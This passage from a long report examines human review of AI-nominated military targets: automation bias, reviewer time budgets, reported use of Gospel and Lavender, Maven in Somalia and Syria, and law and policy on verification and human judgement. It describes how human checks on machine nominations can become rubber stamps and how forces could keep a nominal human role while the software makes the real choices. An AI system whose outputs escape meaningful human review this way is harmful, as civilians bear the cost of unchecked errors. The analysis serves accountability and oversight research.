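The launcher example shows why this trade-off has no general solution. Of the 26 disagreements, the machine was wrong in eight and right in 18. Suppose a reviewer answers before seeing the machine's answer, then overrules the machine in seven of the eight but also in nine of the 18. The final list has 88 right answers, two fewer than if the reviewer had accepted every machine answer. Suppose another reviewer sees the machine's answer first and overrules it in only two of the eight and one of the 18. That list has 91 right answers, even though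 the reviewer let through six of the eight errors they could have caught.

Those totals weight all mistakes equally. A headquarters that considers striking a civilian truck worse than missing a launcher might prefer the first reviewer. It could also treat a disagreement between the reviewer and the machine as a reason to get another image before anyone decides. Having the reviewer answer first creates a record of disagreements that would go unnoticed if the reviewer saw the machine's answer and adopted it.

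### When checking becomes routine

Requiring people to check the targets a machine nominates might teach them how far to trust it. It might also make them complacent after the machine has been right for long enough, or lead each reviewer to rely on the next. Military experiments have tested only the first possibility, and only in part.

Reviewers can learn how reliable a machine is only if they find out whether its answers were correct. In the aircraft experiments, participants received feedback only during the practice rounds, and only on their own answers. Targeting staff may learn little more from pictures of wreckage after a strike. Without feedback, reviewers can come to feel experienced at checking the machine's answers without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

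The way a system explains its output also affects how much people trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the Israeli experiment, the nearest military test, more information made participants more willing to act on the system's recommendations. Researchers would need to test both correct and incorrect recommendations to learn whether the extra information also helps people reject the bad ones.

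The evidence for complacency comes from general research on automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. This may happen because people who check a very accurate machine often see no mistakes. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time, about 37 percent of reviewers who each check 100 nominations would find nothing wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time, practically every reviewer would come across an error.

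A more accurate machine can reduce the number of mistakes that get through even if its reviewers become complacent. Suppose a machine makes ten mistakes in 100 nominations and an alert reviewer catches eight, so two get through. A new version makes only two mistakes, but the reviewer has grown used to its being right and now catches only 30 percent of them, so 1.4 get through on average. If the headquarters still assumes that its reviewers catch 80 percent, it will expect only 0.4 mistakes per 100 nominations to get through, when the actual number is more than three times as high.

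The aircraft and video experiments could not have shown this effect. Each West Point cadet saw ten pictures with an adviser who was right about half the time, so none had a long run of good advice. The Australian trainees saw 12 clips and knew from the start that the labels could be wrong. These conditions should make people more alert than months of work with a reliable system would, so the low rates of automation bias in these studies may be close to the best a force could expect.

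The people in these experiments also had no colleague to rely on. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80 percent of errors working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both stay alert, only 4 percent of errors get past them. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50 percent, 25 percent get through, more than the 20 percent a single careful reviewer would miss.

The survey of war college students gives indirect reason to worry that reviewers will rely on each other's checks, because officers trusted AI more when a human shared control of it and when an outside body regulated it. That trust is reasonable if the other people are really checking. But if an analyst trusts a nomination because a commander will review it, and the commander trusts it because an analyst already has, both are relying on a check that neither has made. Kahn and colleagues suggest using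 teams in laboratory experiments to study whether standard procedures lead people to trust algorithms too much. Researchers could use the same method to test for this problem by telling some reviewers that others will check the target after them and the rest that they are the last to see it.

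## How much checking happens when nominations come by the hundred?

The time available to check each nomination is the number of checkers times the hours they work, divided by the number of nominations. Suppose 20 analysts work a 12-hour shift and software nominates 1,000 targets. They have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes per nomination. If three people must review each nomination, each reviewer has 4.8 minutes for it.

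If opening and reading the target folder takes four minutes, a single reviewer with 14.4 minutes per nomination has 10.4 minutes left for checking. If three reviewers split the same 14.4 minutes, each has 0.8 minutes left, or 2.4 minutes in total. Requiring more signatures can therefore reduce checking unless the headquarters also adds staff.

The average time per nomination can also make checking look more rushed than it is. An experienced analyst may need only a minute to dismiss an obvious crane. If 700 of the 1,000 nominations are that easy, the other 300 can have about 46 minutes each. Deciding this quickly is safe only for refusals, because a mistaken approval may kill the people in a lorry, whereas a mistaken refusal may let a launcher escape.

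If a proper review takes three people half an hour each, the 20 analysts can finish 160 of the 1,000 nominations in a shift. Reviewing all of them properly in that time would take 125 analysts. With only 20, the headquarters can let the other 840 wait while the intelligence behind them ages, shorten the reviews, or have the software rank the list and review only the top 160. With the last option, the software determines which nominations people review.

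### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender, according to people who used it, scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Much of what outsiders know comes from Yuval Abraham's reports for +972 in November 2023 and April 2024, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers.

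The best-known figure for Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the war of May 2021 Gospel produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them. To keep up, staff who used to have about a week for each target would have had to review 100 in a day.

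Six officers told +972 that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. After staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time, the army allowed officers to use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. By these accounts, an officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One officer reported handling dozens of names a day and feeling like no more than a stamp of approval.

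At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to check, which is less than one shift for the 20 analysts in the invented case. At 14.4 minutes each, the same analysts would need 37 shifts. If nine in ten of the people the system wrongly marked were men, the 20-second check for sex would have raised the share of correct names only from 90 to about 91 percent.

The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, and does not show how many of them officers approved or Israel attacked. Some officers remembered one step taking 20 seconds during one period of the war. But by +972's account, the later steps did not make up for a weak check. A tracking tool alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the bomb sometimes fell hours later without anyone confirming that he was still there.

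The Israeli military disputed this account when +972 published it. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own orders.

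An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes those procedures more fully. According to the article, the AI systems are used early, when intelligence about a possible target is being gathered. Other people then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the law. A commander evaluating the target must start from the sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, and then apply professional judgment. The article presents these procedures as an answer to the criticism that fast target generation leaves no room for meaningful human judgment.

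Procedures can address that criticism only if staff had time to follow them, and the article gives no review times or staff numbers. The AI's use early in the process is not very reassuring either, because the early steps determine whose names later reviewers see.

The two sides agree that a person approved the attacks but disagree about what that person had to look at first. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between written rules and practice, or between units. Some may also be about wording, since a database that ranks people by likely membership could fit either side's description.

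Later reporting complicates the account of 20-second, rubber-stamp approvals. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the army had at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to back up a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the paper that troops sometimes attacked with no corroboration. If this is right, the army had a rule requiring a real check and relaxed it as the number of targets rose.

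The New York Times reported the same month that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. That rule would have led to many civilian deaths even if analysts had identified every target correctly. This makes it hard to say how many of the deaths in Gaza would have been prevented by better checking of the machine's nominations.

### A thousand targets in a day

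The US campaign against Iran began faster than any of this, averaging one target every 86 seconds on its first day. By 5 March 2026, its sixth day, US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper of Central Command called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

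A strike rate counts how many targets a force hits in a period, and a review rate counts how many its staff check. The checking can happen months before the strikes, so the first-day figure doesn't show that each target got 86 seconds of review. If the 20 analysts had spent 60 eight-hour working days preparing the 1,000 targets, each target would have had 9.6 hours of work, even though the missiles all flew on one day. The first-day figure would also be the same if nobody had opened the target list for years.

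Many of the opening targets, including the school at Minab, were fixed sites listed in US records before the war. Cooper's figures do not separate targets prepared in advance from those found after the fighting began, so outsiders cannot work out the average time per target. Even if they could, the average would not show whether anyone rechecked the older targets shortly before the strikes.

Reviewers also consider targets that the force never strikes. If they reject half of all nominations, approving 1,000 targets takes 2,000 reviews. A strike rate can therefore understate the reviewers' workload as easily as it can overstate how rushed they are.

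After the first day the pace fell to between 200 and 250 targets a day, probably in part because the force had used up much of its prepared list. The supply of missiles and aircraft would matter too. As the list runs down, a force has to find and check new targets about as fast as it strikes them. A quieter day in the second week could therefore involve less checking per target than the busiest day of the war. The 20 analysts would have about an hour for each of 225 new targets if the software nominated no others.

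Figures for the whole campaign are even harder to interpret. In the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, which links to a Reuters report, Hudson (2026) puts the total at 13,500 US strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, suggested the weapon or only displayed the map. The number of strikes may also differ from the number of targets, because a force may strike one target several times.

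The Pentagon has talked more readily about speed. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold, and said this growth had sped up the coordination of targeting in Central Command's region. On those figures, the average user was handling twice as much data as before. If anything, this suggests less time per item, though much of the data may never have reached a person's screen, and a good tool can help someone get through more material without loss.

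### Somalia before and after Maven

Militaries often argue that AI makes strikes more accurate as well as faster. In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, and The Intercept, an American news site, tested that claim against an early use of Project Maven. They started from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the project's computer vision arrived in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) places the technology at Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces.

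The analysis compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the deaths per strike are calculated from its figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
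| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from one strike in seven to one in five may also be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap of about that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

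The larger difficulty is that the rules changed in the same period. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began relying more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without the software.

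Their timing fits the increase in strikes better than Maven's does. Amnesty International's figures, reported in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, show a surge from April 2017, eight months before Maven. US forces carried out 34 strikes in the rest of that year and 47 in 2018, just under four a month in both periods, so on this count the pace barely changed when Maven arrived. However, Amnesty and Airwars count strikes differently, and Amnesty's figures stop before the end of Airwars' second period, when Maven could have had more effect.

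Airwars' "before" period therefore mixes about 16 months under the old rules with eight under the new, looser ones. A fairer comparison would be between April to November 2017, when the new rules applied but Maven had not arrived, and the same months of 2018. That would leave even fewer strikes to count, and the military would still have to disclose which ones used Maven, which it treats as classified. The Intercept accepts that this secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample.

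Even the number of deaths is in dispute. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of air strikes and raids, while Airwars thought the true number of deaths could be as much as 6,800 percent higher. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes. The command's count would leave almost no civilian casualties to compare before and after Maven.

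*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who defends the system on its record. The data don't show that Maven increased harm either, though many readers will take that from the headline. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply quoted by Bot Mutiny gives no figures.

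According to Manson's book, the early system's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Accuracy here could mean the share of real objects that the models found or the share of their detections that were right. If it was the second, more than seven in ten detections were wrong, and the reliability of an approved target depended almost entirely on the people checking it. The figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which does not suggest unusually strict review.

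### The van at Barisha

The same investigation describes a strike in which Maven's role is much clearer. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

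The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

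If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging who was inside and what they meant to do. Detecting a vehicle cannot establish either. The commander had to make that judgement during a raid, and nobody has published how long it took or what else the commander could see.

This is better evidence of the software's influence than the Somalia figures, because by Shabibi's account the observers had not seen the vehicle until Maven found it, though someone might still have noticed it a minute later. One strike cannot show how often such detections helped, for example by revealing fighters who were about to attack the raiding force. It does show a drawback of finding more things, which is that each additional detection requires another decision from a person who may have no additional time or information.

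### What witnesses told Congress

Witnesses raised the same worry on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

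The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of what happens inside a targeting cell.

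One of the organisations, Human Rights Watch (2026), had already proposed a moratorium that would last until militaries meet several conditions, including that systems run at a speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users". It also wants militaries to ensure that life-and-death decisions do not become automatic in practice while a person still signs off on them.

That condition is hard to enforce as it stands, because a headquarters can always claim that its staff are coping. To make it concrete, a headquarters could measure how long a careful review takes and cap nominations accordingly. In the invented case the cap would be 160 a shift. If the software produced 1,000, the rest would have to wait or the headquarters would have to find 105 more analysts. Commanders would object that an enemy does not keep to such limits. That objection is reasonable for a missile about to be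 launched, but much weaker for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years.

### Rejection rates, review times and error rates

A military could settle much of this argument with numbers that its own software can record. The simplest is the rejection rate, the share of nominations that reviewers turn down. It is easy to misread. In the launcher example, where 49 percent of the machine's nominations are right, different ways of checking would produce these results:

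| What the checker does | Nominations rejected | Approved targets that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Examines all, errors independent of the machine's | 51% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 49% |
| Approves half unread, examines the rest | 26% | 62% |
| Examines all, using the machine's image | 17% | 53% |
| Approves all | 0% | 49% |

A high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers are checking carefully, since deciding by coin flip would score almost as well on that measure as the best reviewer. A rate near zero is more informative, but only to someone who knows how often the machine is wrong. If 99 percent of its nominations are right, reviewers should reject very few.

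Officers have described an error rate for Lavender, so its rejection rate would be a useful test of the two accounts. If 90 percent of its names were right, reviewers who examined each name independently, confirming 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, would have rejected about 18 percent of the list. Officers who checked only that the person was male would have rejected about 1 percent. A rejection rate close to either figure would be strong evidence of which account was true of most approvals.

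Review times limit how much checking a reviewer could have done. Nobody can compare an image with intercepts and older reports in 20 seconds. A 15-minute review may still be inadequate if the reviewer spends it looking at one misleading photograph. The spread of times would be more useful than the average, because an average of 14 minutes could include hundreds of approvals that took a few seconds each. Separate times for approvals and refusals would also help. If staff take ten minutes to refuse a target and ten seconds to approve one, they are probably treating approval as the default.

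Error rates are the most valuable of these figures and the hardest to get, because someone has to find out what each target really was. Investigators can find wrong approvals by examining what was struck, but this won't identify the real targets that reviewers rejected. Counts of civilian deaths are a poor substitute, because a strike on a correctly identified target may kill civilians next door, and a strike on a building wrongly identified as military may kill no one if the building is empty.

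Most official figures from these campaigns don't measure checking. Israel's military and Central Command have given numbers of targets, and the Pentagon has given numbers of users. Kochavi's statement that Israel attacked half of Gospel's targets doesn't establish a rejection rate, because some of the others may still have been awaiting attack. The 90 percent figure for Lavender is an accuracy estimate reported by anonymous officers, and the army disputes their account of the system.

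Some militaries publish the outcomes of their strikes. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Death tolls are very important for accountability, but they don't show how many nominations reviewers considered, how long they took or what they rejected.

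*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but that it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Airwars comparison for the newer versions of Maven would have no official casualty figures to compare with the local reports.

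Some in Washington are trying to get better numbers. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further by requiring a report on the accuracy and reliability of the AI tools used, including their false positives and false negatives. The report would also have to state whether any system had selected targets without a service member's direct confirmation. It would be unclassified, but the Pentagon could put some of its contents in a classified annex.

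## Which decisions do law and military policy reserve for humans?

The law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target. It does not specify how much of that work a machine may do, and it has no general rule requiring a human to approve each strike. Military policies add requirements for weapons that choose their own targets, but many of these requirements do not cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets to an officer.

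### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its targets are military. They have to rule out civilians, civilian objects and anything with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

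The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state. The first feasible precaution listed in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is also to review how accurate and reliable the information about the target is.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A crew under fire is therefore expected to check less than a planner with months to prepare. Analysts would have needed perhaps 250 hours to compare the first-day targets in Iran with recent images, and the United States chose when to begin the campaign, so that check seems to have been feasible.

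The case is harder when software nominates so many targets that staff have only a few minutes for each. The headquarters chose that volume and could have struck fewer targets, but it might argue that nothing more was feasible at that volume. Article 57 does not address a shortage of time that a force has itself created, and this question will become more pressing as software gets faster.

The protocol is clearer about doubt. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a school, house or place of worship is in military use must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. A headquarters that counted an analyst's "I can't tell" as approval would reverse that presumption.

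Aurel Sari, a professor of public international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks in the August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. The attacker must gather information about the target, judge how reliable it is, classify the target in law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is that target. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check that the vehicle on the screen is one, and not an ice-cream van. National manuals support this reading. Norway's requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and the Pentagon's requires them to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target.

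These distinctions help explain what went wrong at Minab. Apparently nobody gathered a recent picture, and senior commanders bypassed the alerts that would have prompted staff to question the record. A naval base is a military objective, so the legal category was sound, but the building at those coordinates was no longer part of a base. Sari cites a study by the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, which rejects classifying objects as military in advance because this "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". By that standard, a building's place on a target list is a reason to check the building and cannot replace that check.

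### Can a machine do part of the work?

When an officer chooses a specific target before launch, people can complete all four tasks by then. They cannot do so for a weapon that finds its own target, because nobody knows which object to check until the weapon has selected it. With the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars, people decide the legal category in advance and the munition carries out the other three tasks.

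The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, leaves more to the machine. It can learn before a strike what certain types of target look like, then compare them with its camera images. It therefore uses a vehicle's appearance as a proxy for its legal status.

Sari concludes that machines may carry out parts of the duty, because Article 57 does not reserve the individual tasks for humans. The people who deploy a machine are still legally bound by the whole duty. They may hand over a task only if they can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account for its performance afterwards.

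The ICRC takes a different view. Its recent position paper, as summarised by Sari, holds that decisions about whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, a person has to make those decisions beforehand. The user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates. To make that realistic, the ICRC proposes strict limits on target types, area, duration and situations of use. It would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people.

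Sari disputes the ICRC's distinction between technical tasks and legal decisions, arguing that a system that compares a sensor reading with a stored profile does some of the information gathering and assessment that Article 57 requires. The ICRC also wants forces to keep gathering information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If no one supervises the weapon, only the machine can do that. And if people had to make every legal judgement before activation, when nobody can yet confirm the specific object, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few commentators accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

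The launcher example tests both positions. Suppose a force releases autonomous weapons over the region with 50 launchers and 950 other objects, and they attack whatever the earlier machine would flag. On average, they would hit 45 launchers and 47.5 other objects. No commander could be satisfied in advance that those strikes would be lawful. In a stretch of desert with 50 launchers and only ten other objects, the same weapons would hit an average of 45 launchers and half of one other object, so about 99 percent of their strikes would hit launchers. The ICRC's limits on area and target type make mistakes rarer in this way, without improving the machine.

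Suppose that 200 lorries carrying refugees drive into the desert after activation. The weapons would hit about ten of them, which would lower the weapons' accuracy to 81 percent. A short time limit makes this less likely, but nobody can rule it out at activation. Sari is right that something has to check the actual object at the time, but that doesn't show that these weapons are fit to do it. Their operators could predict the error rate only if the lorries resembled the vehicles used in testing, so the weapons might well fail Sari's own condition for handing over the task.

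Sari's argument against returning control to an operator before the strike is weaker. Doing so would slow everything down, and Sari calls it "operationally self-defeating". That explains why a force might not want to do it, but Article 57 requires the force to do everything feasible. If the munition can circle for another ten minutes and has a working radio link, sending an operator a picture looks feasible, at least when the target isn't about to fire or escape.

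The dispute should matter less for decision-support systems, because a person picks the specific target and can finish all four tasks before launch. In practice, though, such a system can take over more of the duty than an autonomous weapon does. People decide that hostile radars are lawful targets before anyone launches a Harpy. But deciding whether a particular man belongs to an armed group is a large part of classifying him under the law. If officers accepted Lavender's output after checking only that the target was male, as +972 reported and the Israeli military disputed, the software in effect made that classification. Neither Sari's conditions nor the ICRC's would permit this unless the officers had good grounds of their own for the conclusion.

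### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even a correctly identified target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The case for reserving a targeting judgement for a person is strongest for proportionality.

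No inspection after a strike can establish whether four civilian deaths were excessive for destroying a launcher. Engineers therefore have no agreed set of correct answers on which to train or test a model to make that judgment, and a commander has no error rate to consult before relying on such a model. Identifying launchers is different, because investigators can visit a wreck to find out whether the vehicle was one, so a headquarters can measure how often a machine or an analyst identifies them correctly.

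The answer also depends on facts that a picture of the target doesn't show. Suppose the launcher stands beside a house where a family of four is asleep. Destroying it now is worth far more if it is about to fire at a city than if it ran out of missiles a week ago or if an aircraft could hit it on an empty road in the morning. Software can estimate how many people are in the house and may find reports about the missiles. Someone still has to decide how much risk to the family the military advantage justifies, and that advantage depends on the commander's plan.

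People disagree about these decisions too. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian injury differently. It suggested asking what a reasonable military commander would decide. But if nobody can measure whether a machine weighs lives correctly, the same problem applies to a commander.

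The argument for human judgement here therefore depends on the view that whoever accepts civilian deaths should be able to give reasons for the decision and answer for it, whereas the argument for a second look at a photograph is that it catches errors. A more capable model might give better reasons than a tired colonel, and some people would find that persuasive, but the model still could not answer for the deaths as an officer can.

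A person can also make the decision so far in advance that little judgement remains at the time of the strike. According to The New York Times, an order issued on 7 October 2023 let Israeli officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. Officers could still weigh each case within that limit. But an officer who only checked that the estimate did not exceed 20 would be applying a rule that software could apply just as well, without considering the target's military value.

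With an autonomous weapon, the weighing cannot be completed before launch, because nobody yet knows what will be near the target. Sari describes three ways to handle this. The weapon could hand the decision back to an operator. It could make the decision itself, which Sari says is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off the attack whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle. This last option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon would have to break off even when only civilian property was at risk, so it could attack very little in a town.

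### What counts as "appropriate" judgement

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected.

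The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, says it calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A commander could satisfy it by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates on its own.

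The directive is more specific about who must review a new autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally must approve it before formal development begins. A similar group must approve it again before forces use it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the relevant congressional committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act does not require a further notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

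The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. In his January AI strategy memo, which gives a better idea of the department's priorities, Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

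British policy uses similar language. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain operates under "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024. Oversight could be a weaker requirement than judgement, since a person can oversee a system by watching it and being able to stop it. An earlier British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

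The word "appropriate" recurs in these policies for a practical reason. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a planned strike on a warehouse allow very different amounts of human attention, and a single rule strict enough for the warehouse strike could keep the gun from firing in time to save the ship. Sari, writing about similar wording in the UN talks, thinks a shallow definition would be worse than none because it could distort the detailed rules that states write for themselves. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell when a force has broken the rule, because a military could call a 20-second review appropriate and they could not use the wording to prove it wrong.

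### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, such as a munition that circles an area looking for a radar. It generally doesn't cover Maven, the software that drew up a list of 1,000 targets for the first day of a war, because Maven doesn't fire anything and, according to Pentagon officials, doesn't select targets on its own.

Other US rules only partly fill this gap. A CNN report carried by KTVZ describes a law that makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but places no explicit limits on where forces may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of these decisions raises new questions about when, and how often, a human needs to be involved.

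The 2026 defence act requires testing of some decision-support software. The Pentagon must develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, including their performance, by June 2027 and apply it to every major system by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, a threshold that Maven almost certainly meets. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum level of performance. An assessment could show how often Maven misidentifies a vehicle, but the act does not use that error rate to decide how carefully a person must check the vehicle before a strike.

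The broadest international commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. Its description of AI includes systems that generate recommendations, so it covers targeting software as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they will keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command. They also say they will train the people who use it or approve its use to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify which decisions a person must make.

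The United Nations talks have focused on weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. The chair's draft of June 2026 describes these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The experts removed the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December.

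Sari argues that the repeated argument over that word was misplaced, because neither identification nor selection is a single act performed wholly by a person or a machine. In NATO's process, for example, every stage from political guidance to validation removes some possible targets. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target and set the confidence threshold the machine must meet. The draft accounts for this by treating a weapon as autonomous if the machine picks the specific target, even when people have chosen the set of possible targets.

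A system falls outside the definition if a person picks the specific target, which is why decision-support tools are excluded. This gives forces a simple way to avoid the rules. Suppose a weapon searches an area, sends an operator a list of 100 vehicles and attacks those the operator accepts. If the operator accepts the whole list unread, the machine has made every real choice, but a force could still describe it as a tool that informs human decisions. Sari sees a similar risk that a force could escape the definition by giving a human a nominal part in one function, and proposes defining selection broadly enough to include identification. That would help when an operator merely confirms a machine's label, but probably not when the operator formally chooses each target without having time to look at it.

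The draft also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must answer for the assessment but may leave parts of it to a machine. A stricter reading, which fits the ICRC's position, is that a machine may never make any part of it. Sari defends the looser reading, arguing that the stricter one would outlaw every weapon the draft is meant to regulate.

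At a conference in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep the present definition of autonomous weapons, even a binding agreement would not cover software that draws up target lists for people to approve.

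### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

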